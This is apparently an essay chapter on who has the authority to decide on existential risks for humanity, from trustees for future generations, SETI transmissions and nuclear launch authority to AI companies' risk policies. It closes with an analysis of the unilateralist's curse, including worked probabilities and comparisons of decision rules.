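### Who would the future voters be?

A decision about the future also affects who will live in it. Each person comes from one particular egg and sperm, so if her parents had conceived a child a month later, they would have had someone else. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a century or two, perhaps nobody alive would have existed without the ban.

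The philosopher Derek Parfit called the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem. Thompson's example is energy policy. If we use up the world's resources, we don't make anyone in the distant future worse off, because under a more careful policy those people would never have existed.

It is very hard to cast a proxy vote for future people, because the policy chosen affects who will exist. Suppose policy X would lead to 10 billion people with good lives, and policy Y to 20 billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. If each possible person votes for the policy under which she exists, Y wins by two to one, merely because it creates more voters. Limiting the vote to people who will actually exist doesn't help, since the result determines who they are.

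The decision also affects what future people will want. Baum imagines a powerful AI that manages the world according to humanity's wishes. If only humans have standing and most of them prefer to stay human, no posthumans will ever exist to object. If posthumans also have standing, the AI must weigh their desire to exist against the human desire to stay human.

If someone who might never exist had a claim to be created, every couple who stopped at two children would wrong a third, which few people believe. A claim needs someone to hold it, and if she is never born, nobody has gone without anything. For the same reason, she seems to have no claim to be consulted about her own creation. Thompson makes a related point about theories that derive justice from an agreement. If the agreement settles who will exist, it makes no sense to include people who won't exist once the others have concluded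 it.

If we bury nuclear waste that leaks in 300 years, it will poison real people, whoever they turn out to be. Arguably they have a claim against us even if they would never have been born without the power station. But if humanity goes extinct, no later people will exist. If only people who exist at some time can have claims, the complaints against extinction belong to those who are alive when it happens.

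Many people find this hard to accept, because the loss of everything humanity might have become seems to be a large part of what makes extinction bad. They can keep that belief without giving rights to possible people. Thompson suggests representing something like the value of future human flourishing, rather than the claims of individuals. But this is a value of living people, who disagree about it. Baum discusses the philosopher David Benatar, who thinks that creating a person can harm her but never benefit her, and concludes that humanity should die out after the present generation. A proxy who agreed with Benatar and had a vote for each possible future person could cast trillions of votes for extinction.

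John Rawls proposed that, in deciding how much to save, each generation should follow the principle it would want all earlier generations to have followed. We could apply this test to existential risk by asking, for example, what chance of igniting the atmosphere we would have wanted the physicists of 1945 to accept. The people answering are real rather than merely possible, although most of them might not exist if the physicists had decided differently.

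### Trustees for the future

Some theorists would reserve seats in parliament, typically two, for representatives of the future. Thompson objects that the number is arbitrary and that there is no good way to elect them. Andrew Dobson would have members of environmental groups elect them, which gives those members two votes each and everyone else one. Kristian Ekeli would give every citizen a second vote, but then the government would have to decide which parties were really devoted to the future.

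Thompson would instead appoint trustees outside the legislature to protect the democratic process rather than future people's welfare in general. We can't know much about what people will want in 2300, but we can be fairly sure they will need some way of making decisions together. So the present generation should leave later ones at least as much capacity to make collective decisions as it has. In a more demanding version, it should give them as much control as it can without losing control over its own decisions. This principle avoids the non-identity problem because it doesn't refer to particular people.

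The trustees could be experts on a commission or ordinary citizens in an assembly chosen more or less at random. They could temporarily suspend a government's action, subject to review by independent judges, and require the government to justify any damage to future citizens' control. They would have an obvious reason to oppose an AI-enabled dictatorship that nobody could remove. Their reason to oppose extinction is less clear, because Thompson's principle assumes there will be future citizens and gives no reason why there should be.

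Thompson expects that real trustees are more likely to have too little power than too much. The record in Wales supports him. A 2015 Act requires Welsh public bodies to meet present needs without compromising those of future generations, and a Future Generations Commissioner advises them and reviews their work. In *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh Parliament, found mixed results after ten years. The commissioner's strongest power is to investigate a public body, which must then respond to the recommendations but need not follow them. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, used this power twice and told the committee that the threat of it had sometimes been enough. Her successor, Derek Walker, has not used it. He said public bodies were getting better at applying the Act but Wales was not on track to meet its goals.

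The Welsh Government also funds the commissioner, so ministers control the budget of someone whose job includes criticising them. The committee wanted the Senedd to appoint and fund the commissioner instead, and asked the next government to consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court. Walker also proposed, in the think tank IWA's *A Senedd that works for Future Generations* (2026), that the Senedd set up a Committee for the Future.

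Israel once had a commissioner for future generations who could delay legislation. Two academics told the Welsh committee that these greater powers ultimately led to the post being abolished after a single term. One case doesn't prove much, but such a post can last only as long as people alive today allow it.

World leaders adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* in September 2024. It defines future generations as those that do not yet exist, which excludes today's children. *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) describes it as the first intergovernmental agreement to formally recognise the interests of people not yet born. Member states took note of a proposal for a Special Envoy for Future Generations, but in June 2025 their budget committee declined to fund the post. The UN has since put the appointment on hold, citing its finances and reforms.

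Other work continues, including plans for a network of officials across UN bodies to encourage long-term thinking. The General Assembly will review progress in 2028. Tilbury contrasts this with the European Commission, which adopted a strategy on fairness between generations in March 2026. Under the strategy, the EU's normal policymaking rules include a check on how major proposals affect young people. None of these arrangements would let anyone stop a state or a company from risking extinction.

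### Who chooses the trustee, and who would notice a mistake?

Future people can't dismiss their advocates the way an ordinary client can dismiss her lawyer. Bliss, in *Existential Advocacy*, studied lawyers and other advocates who work to reduce existential risk, one of whom said that future generations "don't get to chime in because: no time travel". Hyams (2022) proposes choosing representatives by criteria that future generations could hypothetically accept, and expects that such representatives would also be more effective. These criteria might exclude a trustee who owns shares in the company she is supposed to restrain, but they are less useful for choosing between two honest trustees who disagree. One might oppose superhuman AI because it could wipe out humanity, while the other supports it because it could protect humanity from other dangers. Both would represent the same trillions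 of future people, none of whom could say which trustee was right.

A child with a trust fund can inspect the accounts when she grows up, and sue if necessary. Thompson concedes that future people cannot hold their trustees to account, and relies instead on the duties of the role. People born next year will be able to say in 2056 whether the trustees of 2026 served them well, which provides some check on slower harms. But if a trustee approves a project that causes extinction, nobody will be left to discover the mistake, and if she blocks a safe one, nobody may ever learn that it was safe. It therefore seems wiser to let trustees delay decisions and demand reasons, with the living able to overrule them, than to give them a block of votes.

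### Animals and AI systems

Baum asks whether standing should extend beyond humans. Robots that learned their values only from people could continue the mistreatment of farm animals, and he thinks that giving the animals standing might greatly reduce it. But animals can't state their preferences, so humans would have to guess them, and a proxy for farm animals might well prefer that humanity end. AI systems could come to outnumber humanity, because anyone with enough computers could copy them. Baum thinks it would arguably be unjust to exclude AI systems simply because they would outvote humans, and compares this to apartheid South Africa, where a white minority disenfranchised the black majority. The comparison is weaker if someone makes the copies in order to win the vote. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy would avoid the dilemma by never building AI systems that merit standing, though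 Baum points out that this could mean giving up some of the most capable machines.

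## When one person or a few decide for everyone

Unlike a trustee for future generations, most of the people who could endanger humanity today hold no office created to represent the people they put at risk. An astronomer with access to a powerful transmitter could signal a nearby star, and the head of an AI company could approve a more dangerous model, without asking the public. A president is elected, but only by the voters of one country.

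### Speaking for others

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished four views of representation in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Formalistic representation concerns the arrangements for authorising a representative before she acts and holding her accountable afterwards. A descriptive representative resembles the people she represents. A symbolic representative stands for them as a flag or a monarch stands for a country. A substantive representative acts in their interests. A journal article also called *Political Representation* adds that a substantive representative must respond to people's wishes too, so she should be neither an independent expert nor someone who merely carries out instructions.

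Being authorised to act for someone, resembling them and merely being able to act are different things, and a person can have one without another. If a woman authorises her lawyer to sell her house, he can sell it even if they have nothing in common. Her identical twin has no right to sell it, despite the resemblance. A burglar who finds the keys can let anybody in without her authorisation.

Pitkin traced to Thomas Hobbes the view that authorising someone to act also makes you responsible for what he does. If a woman authorises someone to make a sale for her, she has to live with it as if she had made it herself. Similarly, if an astronomer's signal counts as humanity's own act, humanity has accepted the danger. If it doesn't, a few people have imposed the danger on everyone else.

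It is hard to see how one person's act could count as humanity's. No institution can authorise someone to act for all humanity. The UN General Assembly comes closest, but it represents governments, not all of them freely elected. Nobody can hold the person accountable afterwards if the worst outcome leaves nobody to dismiss them. No single person is representative of 8.3 billion others, though a large assembly chosen by lot might be.

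That leaves acting in people's interests and in line with their wishes. Suppose an asteroid will hit tomorrow, and one engineer can launch the only rocket that would deflect it. Nobody has authorised her, but nearly everyone would want her to do it, and most of us would say she acted for humanity. Similarly, a passer-by acts for an unconscious man when she pulls him out of a burning car. But she couldn't give the same defence if she injected him with an experimental drug that might cure his arthritis or kill him. People differ about whether they would take such a drug, and most of the decisions in dispute are more like this case than like the rescue.

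### Messages to the stars

In the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), astronomers have looked for signals from other civilisations since 1960. A few people have also sent messages, and *SETI and Democracy* (Hatfield and Trueblood, 2020) examines who composed them. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Frank Drake and the artist Linda Salzman Sagan took three weeks to develop the plaques that the Pioneer 10 and 11 spacecraft carried into space in 1972 and 1973. About four people, led by Drake, wrote the radio message that the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico sent in 1974. NASA selected a committee of six, chaired by Sagan, for the records aboard the two Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977. The committee worked for about a year, and NASA vetoed some of its choices.

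Fewer than ten people worked on each message, but they tried to make the contents resemble humanity, as *Speaking Out to Outer Space* (Zapp, 2023) describes. The Pioneer plaques show a naked man raising his hand and a naked woman standing beside him. Critics complained that the woman looked like a passive bystander and that both figures looked white. The Sagans had wanted figures that could belong to any race, but couldn't achieve this with outlines alone. The Voyager records represented more people, with greetings in 55 languages spoken by 65 per cent of the world's population. But making a message resemble humanity didn't give its makers humanity's permission to send it.

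The early messages probably put nobody in much danger. The Arecibo signal is headed for a star cluster about 25,000 light years away, so no reply could arrive for 50,000 years. It may also be hard to read. In American Scientist's *Who Should Speak for the Earth?* (2021), a teacher writes that students struggle with most of it apart from the human stick figure. Later senders chose closer targets. In 1999 a team led by the Russian astronomer Alexander Zaitsev beamed a message called Cosmic Call to four nearby Sun-like stars without consulting other SETI scientists, according to Universe Today's *Who Speaks for Earth?*.

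In 2008 Zaitsev worked with the media company RDF and the social network Bebo to send what they called the first democratically selected message. About half a million of Bebo's 12 million users, or roughly one in 14,000 of the people then alive, took part in choosing the 500 texts to send. The signal should reach the planet Gliese 581c by 2029.

Even if all of humanity had voted, they would have decided only what the message said, not whether to send it. If the message is dangerous, it is dangerous because it reveals where we are, whatever it says. Bebo users who thought that nobody should transmit could abstain, but abstaining didn't count as a vote for silence. Goodin's point about options left off the ballot applies here, because the people who set the question had already decided to transmit.

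Zapp studied 14 messages from 1962 to 2018 and found that their authors were at first political and scientific elites and later a mixture that included businesses and crowds. One project, in 2013, gave each user a free message and charged 25 cents for each additional one. Zapp calls the result "organized irresponsibility", the sociologist Ulrich Beck's phrase for a situation in which many people contribute to a risk and nobody takes responsibility for it.

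Perhaps no message to extraterrestrials needs to speak for everyone. The psychologist Douglas Vakoch (2007), in *Metalaw as a Foundation for Active SETI*, thinks that a text limited to what all humans agree on would be impoverished and perhaps very short. He reports the physicist Freeman Dyson's view that a confusion of conflicting replies would represent humankind rather well, since we disagree. This is a good answer to the question of what to say, because people can send many different messages. But it doesn't help us decide whether to say anything, because a single transmission ends the silence even for those who wanted to keep it. If many people are each free to transmit, someone may do so even when most of them judge it unwise, a problem called the unilateralist's curse.

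### Protocols for replying and for speaking first

Scientists have tried to write rules for messages to extraterrestrials. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989) states that nobody should reply to a signal before "appropriate international consultations" have taken place, and leaves the procedure to a separate agreement. The academy's SETI committee then proposed a more ambitious text, the *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995), under which the UN General Assembly would consider deciding whether to send a message and what it should contain. Any message would go out on behalf of all humankind, and the public would see it in advance.

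In 2010 the academy revised its rules on replies. Signatories promised not to respond without the "guidance and consent" of a broadly representative body such as the UN, according to the text reproduced in NASA Watch's *We just sent a message to try to talk to aliens*. The Space Review's *Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter?* reported that in 2015 a group including the science fiction writer David Brin and Elon Musk went further and called for a worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion before anyone sent any message, because nobody can know whether the listeners would be friendly.

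More than 350 researchers and practitioners contributed to the latest revision, the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026). In a press release, the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) described replying as a decision that belongs to all of humanity. Under the declaration, researchers should not reply until consultations through the UN and similar bodies have reached an outcome. But the revision drops the word "consent", so it is unclear whose agreement would be enough. It also leaves the procedure to a separate agreement, as the first declaration did in 1989.

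A footnote excludes messages sent before anyone has detected a signal. An astronomer who detected one should therefore wait for the UN before replying, but one who had detected nothing could transmit without consulting anyone. A scientist in HuffPost objected to this gap in the earlier rules: "Nobody elected us." On this view, access to a telescope gives no one the right to speak for the people of Earth. Vakoch has defended treating the two cases differently, arguing that legal precedents are most useful when both parties know that the other exists. That may justify different procedures, but it is a weak reason to require consultation in only one case, because the people at risk are the same in both.

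### The case for transmitting anyway

Vakoch also argued for sending messages now, in Cato Unbound's *The Importance of Active SETI* (2014). He said any civilisation able to travel here would already know about us from our television signals. At a press conference that The Space Review covered, the astronomer Seth Shostak estimated that our own equipment would need to be between 100 and a million times more sensitive to detect such signals from 100 light years away. But he said sensitivity improves about a hundredfold each century, so a civilisation three centuries ahead of us could detect them. Brin disagreed, and thought the signals too faint for even an advanced civilisation to detect at interstellar distances.

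If extraterrestrials already know about us from our television signals, it isn't obvious what a message would achieve. Vakoch suggests that they may be keeping quiet to avoid disturbing us, and might answer only if we addressed them on purpose. But if a deliberate message could change what they do, it could also change it for the worse, so the television signals don't prove that sending one is safe.

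His argument about procedure is stronger. The academy's SETI committee voted three times on whether to require international discussion before any unsolicited message, and the proposal never won a majority. Vakoch thinks one reason was that nobody had said what such a discussion would involve. If it meant UN approval, the General Assembly would be unlikely to put the matter on its agenda before anyone had found a signal. Requiring consultation would then effectively ban these messages, though nobody had voted for a ban. Shostak likewise said he didn't know what the test for permission would be.

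Still, Vakoch accepts that anyone who plans to transmit has a duty to encourage international discussion, even if no official body will lead it. He gives two examples, a workshop with speakers from six countries and a website that collected suggestions from people in more than 70. Both dealt with what a message should contain, so they share the weakness of the Bebo vote.

Critics of messaging extraterrestrials mostly ask for delay. Michael Michaud told Nautilus that the purpose is to make a rational decision, not to prevent communication. Each year of waiting postpones any reply by a year, but people who wait can still transmit later, while nobody can recall a signal once it is sent. That seems a good reason to put the burden of winning agreement on those who want to transmit.

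Waiting may not show us whether sending a message to extraterrestrials would be worthwhile. In *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, Haqq-Misra (2018) writes the value of sending one as pM − C, where p is the probability that someone detects it, M is the expected value to us of their response, and C is the cost of transmitting. People disagree about whether M is positive or negative. Haqq-Misra tries to prove that only an actual detection could settle this. His attempted proof converts the question into the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop running and which Alan Turing showed no general method can solve.

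The proof appears to do the conversion in the wrong direction. Easy questions can be converted into halting problems too, so the conversion doesn't show that a question is unanswerable. To show that, he would need to convert the halting problem into the question about messages. His conclusion is plausible without the proof, since astronomers can't study the intentions of beings they haven't found. But evidence can change the probabilities without settling the question. In the same Cato Unbound debate, Robin Hanson expected astronomy to reveal much more about how likely such beings are and what they might be like.

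Haqq-Misra discusses a policy of assuming that M is zero until someone makes contact. Under this policy, the only loss from transmitting is the money spent, C, so rich sponsors may transmit at their own expense. This overlooks that M would affect everybody, not only the sponsors who pay C.

A sceptic in The New Atlantis answered the question "Who speaks for Earth?" with "nobody, thank goodness", given how existing global institutions work. That view has some merit. But without an agreed approach, a group of critics warned in Centauri Dreams' *METI* (2017), the decision whether to message extraterrestrials may fall to whoever has a powerful enough transmitter. Gertz (2017) therefore wants regulation by government agencies, national laws and treaties. These could stop a sponsor from acting alone, even if they never gave anyone the right to speak for the planet.

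### Whom the British would trust with a reply

Hatfield and Trueblood used a Survation poll of 2,000 UK adults in September 2019 to ask the public who should decide. In the first of two questions, respondents imagined that scientists had received an unambiguous message from a distant planet and chose how humanity should decide on its response.

| Who should determine the response | Share |
|---|---|
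| A team of scientists | 39% |
| Elected representatives | 15% |
| A planet-wide referendum | 11% |
| A citizens' assembly of randomly selected adults | 11% |
| Don't know | 23% |

Scientists were the most popular choice by a wide margin. But 37 per cent chose one of the other three options, which all leave the decision to the public or its representatives, so the sample was almost evenly split between experts and some form of democracy. People who met the researchers in person mostly wanted a mixture. A few suggested flipping a coin, or leaving the decision to David Attenborough or the Queen. The one member of parliament the researchers asked said only that a referendum was the wrong answer.

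The second question was how people would vote in a world referendum on replying. Fifty-six per cent would vote to make contact and 13 per cent would vote against, while 10 per cent would not vote and 21 per cent didn't know. Of those who picked a side, 81 per cent were in favour. In a 2015 YouGov poll on communicating with extraterrestrials, 46 per cent were in favour and 33 per cent against, which is 58 per cent support among those with a view. Both polls found more support than opposition, but the gap between 81 and 58 per cent suggests that many people had no settled opinion and that the wording mattered.

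Neither result gives anyone the authority to transmit. The sample was British, and British adults are under 1 per cent of humanity. The survey also asked about answering a message that had already arrived, and someone willing to answer might well be unwilling to send the first message. Still, the first result counts against the assumption that people resent leaving such choices to scientists. If a majority of humanity chose a team of scientists, the team would have a kind of authorisation that Sagan's committee never had.

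Hatfield and Trueblood recommend a process driven by scientists nominated by different regions of the world, with citizens' assemblies, polls and a role for politicians who specialise in science. They quote Churchill's maxim that scientists should be "on tap, but not on top", which seems to conflict with their proposal. They take a better reason for caution from Pitkin, who thought that political questions usually mix facts and values too closely for an expert to supply the correct answer. An astronomer may know better than anyone whether a signal is real, but has no special knowledge of how much danger other people should accept to answer it.

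### The president and the bomb

The president of the United States can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. He may consult advisers, but neither Congress nor the defence secretary can veto the order. The officers who receive it check that it came from him, but their job doesn't include judging whether it is wise. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the US nuclear forces, told a Senate hearing in 2017 that officers could refuse an illegal order, but that he didn't know exactly what would happen next.

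Unlike the astronomers, a president has authorisation, but only from a small part of humanity. About 77 million people voted for Donald Trump in 2024, less than 1 per cent of the world's population. An all-out nuclear war would kill people in countries that took no part in it, if smoke from burning cities blocked enough sunlight to ruin harvests.

The literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that even Americans have not properly given this authority. The US Constitution reserves to Congress the power to declare war, so a large assembly must debate a war before it starts. Scarry also reads the Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms, as spreading military power across the whole population. A conventional war needs hundreds of thousands of soldiers and stops if enough of them refuse to fight. A nuclear strike needs very few people, so it avoids both checks.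 She concludes that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democratic government and that the country should give them up.

Her reading of the Second Amendment is unusual, and many people who share her worry would not base their argument on it. But the point about soldiers doesn't depend on that reading. When a leader needs many people's help to do something terrible, each of them has a small say in whether it happens.

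Defenders of sole authority argue that a president may not have time to consult Congress during a nuclear attack. A missile launched from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner. After the military had detected the attack and briefed him, a president might have only a few minutes to decide. If he had to assemble Congress first, an enemy might hope to destroy the government before it could retaliate, and the threat of retaliation would deter less. Defenders also argue that somebody must control the weapons, and that an elected civilian is a better choice than a general. Harry Truman took this view in August 1945, when he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express authority.

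The need for speed is a strong argument for letting a president alone order nuclear retaliation, but a weak one for letting a president alone start a nuclear war. At the 2017 hearing, the political scientist Peter Feaver distinguished cases in which the military wakes the president from cases in which the president wakes the military. In the second kind, others usually have time to take part. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill to forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorised the strike. In *The President and the Bomb* (2018), Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed a lighter check, under which the defence secretary would confirm that an order was valid and the attorney general would confirm that it was legal.

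Supporters of the present system reply that the United States protects allies partly by threatening to use nuclear weapons first, and that a threat which needs a vote in Congress is less frightening. They add that a president may have good evidence of an attack that is about to begin. These are real drawbacks, but they have to be weighed against the chance that one person, who may be drunk, ill or badly informed, starts a war that nobody else wanted. Requiring a second signature would reduce that chance with little delay.

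None of these reforms would give foreigners a say. A declaration of war by Congress would be a decision by the representatives of 4 per cent of humanity. Scarry's remedy, abolition, would do more for the other 96 per cent, because it matters less who is in charge if no one can destroy everybody.

### AI companies and the risk they accept

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. All three companies have continued to build more capable systems. Their leaders often argue that if they stopped, less careful rivals would take the lead.

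The AI companies have written policies that set out which safeguards each dangerous ability would require. Each company also runs many of the tests, interprets the results and can change the rules. When OpenAI revised its policy in April 2025, for example, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The danger everyone faces therefore depends partly on how much risk a few executives are willing to take.

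More than a billion people use these products, but that doesn't mean the public has approved the project. *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called the "democratization of AI" the only fair and safe path and warned against concentrating data and computing power in a few companies or governments. He seems to mean mainly that many people should have access to AI. But a student who uses a chatbot for her homework hasn't agreed to the construction of a superhuman successor. Like the Bebo users, she can decide what to type but not whether the project goes ahead.

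In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Experts are best placed to judge whether the technology is safe, but not to decide whether the public wants it. Even a company that proved its system was 99 per cent safe would still have to ask people whether they wanted to take the remaining risk.

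The statement doesn't specify which public must agree, how strong its support must be, or how anyone would measure it. Vakoch's worry about messaging applies here too, because a condition nobody knows how to satisfy may become a permanent ban. Given the stakes, that may be the better mistake to make. Another proposal avoids the problem by setting a date. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world would be ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A date is easier to check than public support, but somebody would still have to decide in 2040 whether the world was ready.

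The leading companies could also agree on limits on how capable their systems may become. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show the others that it had adequate safeguards. They would need a measure of capability that all of them accepted and none could easily game.

Such an agreement among companies could make everyone safer, particularly by removing the excuse that a rival would go ahead anyway. But it only spreads the decision from one group of executives to several. The companies might examine one another's safeguards carefully without anyone asking the public how much risk it would accept.

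Governments could ask on the public's behalf, but the companies have influence over governments too, because the people who would need the public's authorisation are helping to choose the politicians who could give it. When OpenAI published a set of policy ideas in April 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that it was a real improvement on earlier documents. He also pointed to OpenAI executives' work with Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry.

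Congress could still take part of the decision away from the companies. It could, for example, require a company to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model, or put government evaluators inside the companies to watch the work as it happens.

The timing of these powers matters as much as their strength. If a system could cause a catastrophe during training or testing, a rule that applied only at release would come too late, and the evaluators inside the companies would be more useful protection. American regulation of either kind would move part of the decision from executives accountable to shareholders to officials indirectly accountable to American voters. A regulator in Washington might protect a farmer in Kenya as well as any trustee could, but the farmer would have no say in appointing or removing that regulator.

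## Why independent deciders act too often

Even if everyone able to endanger humanity, from astronomers with transmitters to heads of AI companies, acted only when they believed it would benefit everyone, harmful actions would still happen too often. Anyone can misjudge an action, and if any one of several people can take it alone, the most optimistic of them decides for all. This is the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is the arrival of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them, but it took only one, Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two in 1859 and thought they could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

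### One optimist is enough

The model has N agents who all want what is best for everyone. A possible action has a true value, which is positive if the action would do good on balance and negative if it would do harm. This value is the same whoever acts, and nobody knows it. Each agent's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. The errors are independent, so knowing one agent's error would not help predict another's. Each agent acts if their own estimate is above zero.

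Suppose the action is harmful, and let p be the chance that any one agent wrongly judges it to be good. An agent avoids this mistake with probability 1 − p, and all N agents avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that somebody acts is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose an action has a true value of −1 and agents' errors follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An agent will think the action good only if their error is greater than 1, so p is only about 0.16. But the chance that at least one agent acts is about 50 per cent with four agents, 58 per cent with five and 97 per cent with twenty, even though each agent is as careful as before. The highest of four errors averages about 1.03, just enough to make this action look worthwhile.

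The worse an action is, the fewer agents mistake it for a good one. If the true value is −2, the probability p that any one agent acts is about 0.023, and the chance that at least one of five agents acts is 11 per cent. With a hundred agents, it is 90 per cent. A dangerous technology therefore becomes more dangerous as it gets cheaper and more people own it, even if the new owners are as careful as the old ones.

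By contrast, a good action fails to happen only if every agent is too pessimistic about it. With four agents and a true value of +1, the chance of that is less than one in a thousand.

The early history of the atomic bomb may be a real example of this problem. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists could discover the same thing, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak, but any other physicist who had kept the same secret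 had no way to stop him.

### When anyone can block

The curse also works in reverse when any one agent can block a proposal. Suppose a proposal has a true value of +1, and each of five agents has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging it to be harmful. There is then a 58 per cent chance that at least one of them blocks it. The most pessimistic agent decides for everyone, which can be just as dangerous as the original problem. For example, if five governments all had to approve a mission to deflect an asteroid, one mistaken refusal could lead to human extinction.

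Bostrom and colleagues give the UN Security Council as an example. A resolution fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). In June 2025, 14 members voted for a permanent ceasefire in Gaza, but the United States alone blocked it (Global Issues, *US vetoes Security Council resolution demanding permanent ceasefire in Gaza*, 2025). *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes and 265 blocked proposals by April 2026. The veto's effect is larger than these counts show, because members often weaken or abandon a draft when they expect a veto. Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) calls this the "pocket veto". Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working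 days of most vetoes to discuss them, but it cannot override them.

Many of these vetoes may not have been honest mistakes. If equally careful members blocked proposals because of random errors, they would cast roughly equal numbers of vetoes. But the Soviet Union cast 51 of the 60 vetoes against applications for UN membership, while Britain and France cast none. Bostrom and colleagues accept that some vetoes reflect national interests, although governments usually appeal to the common good. In October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft supporting Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara, as Lederer (2026) reported in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*. Russia has long favoured a referendum there with independence as an option, but none has been held because of disagreement about who may vote. The two governments seem to want different outcomes, so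 correcting their estimates would probably not make them agree.

### Talking it over, or discounting one's own opinion

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people who are acting for the common good and could each act or block action alone. Each person should do so less readily, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They could do this by deliberating together, discounting their own estimates, or deferring to the group.

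Deliberation helps because the optimist may learn what everyone else has noticed. But the people involved may not know who the others are, and sometimes the discussion itself causes harm. Scientists who had accidentally created an airborne form of HIV could not ask the world whether to reveal it without revealing it. Groups can also deliberate badly. Sunstein (2005) explains in *Group Judgments* that members often withhold what they know, either because other people's statements seem to count against it or because of social pressure. If five people all copy the most confident speaker, they are no more reliable than that speaker alone.

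An agent who can't consult the others can still reason about them, as a careful bidder does at an auction. When several companies bid for an oilfield, each with its own estimate of how much oil is there, the highest bidder is probably the one that overestimated the most, so it tends to pay too much. Economists call this the winner's curse, and the remedy is to bid less than one's estimate. Similarly, an agent's decision to act makes a difference only if nobody else acts. In that case, the others probably all think the action is a bad idea, which is evidence that it is worse than it looks.

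The more agents are able to act, the more each should discount their own estimate. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, the true values of possible actions and the errors in agents' estimates follow the same bell curve, centred on 0, so half of all actions are good. A lone agent should act if their estimate is above 0. Two agents should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four only if it is above 1. With four agents and a true value of −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that somebody acts from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. The higher threshold also leaves about a 6 per cent chance that nobody takes an action with a true value of +1.

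A blog post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, takes this reasoning further. In its example, any of fifteen researchers can publish a paper that is as likely to be harmful as beneficial, and each has an impression of it that is right 75 per cent of the time. If they all trust their impressions and the paper is harmful, there is a 99 per cent chance that somebody publishes it. A more thoughtful researcher notices that her choice matters only if none of the other fourteen publishes, which suggests that they think the paper is harmful, so she holds back too. But if they all reason this way, the fact that the others haven't published is no longer evidence that the paper is harmful, and she might as well trust her own impression.

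Researchers can allow for one another's decisions without conferring if each one with a favourable impression publishes with a probability of about 15 per cent. A harmful paper then has a 43 per cent chance of being published, down from 99 per cent when everyone acts on their own impression, and a beneficial paper has an 18 per cent chance of going unpublished. A majority vote of the same fifteen people would work much better, since it would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

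Many people don't discount enough. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) includes results from a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman, in which bids averaged 3.78 when fully rational bidders would have offered about 3.00. Companies seem to do better, and the blog post cites a study of federal auctions that found their bidding impressively rational. But companies that bid regularly can learn from overpaying, and that kind of learning is impossible when the mistake causes extinction.

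### Leaving the decision to the group

An agent who still thinks everyone else is wrong can let the group decide anyway. Bostrom and colleagues summarize this as "comply in action, defy in thought". Their simplest example is a rule that only the tallest person able to act may decide. This rule removes the group's bias because tall people are no more optimistic than short ones, but few people would accept it.

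The table compares this rule with some others for five agents and the same bell curve of errors. The harmful action has a true value of −1 and the good one +1.

| Rule | Harmful action goes ahead | Good action doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can act | 58% | 0.01% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| The group averages its estimates | 1% | 1% |
| Anyone can block | 0.01% | 58% |

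A majority vote does well because at least three of the five agents must make the same mistake for the group to get it wrong. Condorcet's jury theorem extends this advantage to larger groups. Averaging the agents' estimates does slightly better, but only if they share them honestly. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than a missed opportunity might prefer to let any agent block a proposal, but would have to accept that most proposals of this quality would be blocked.

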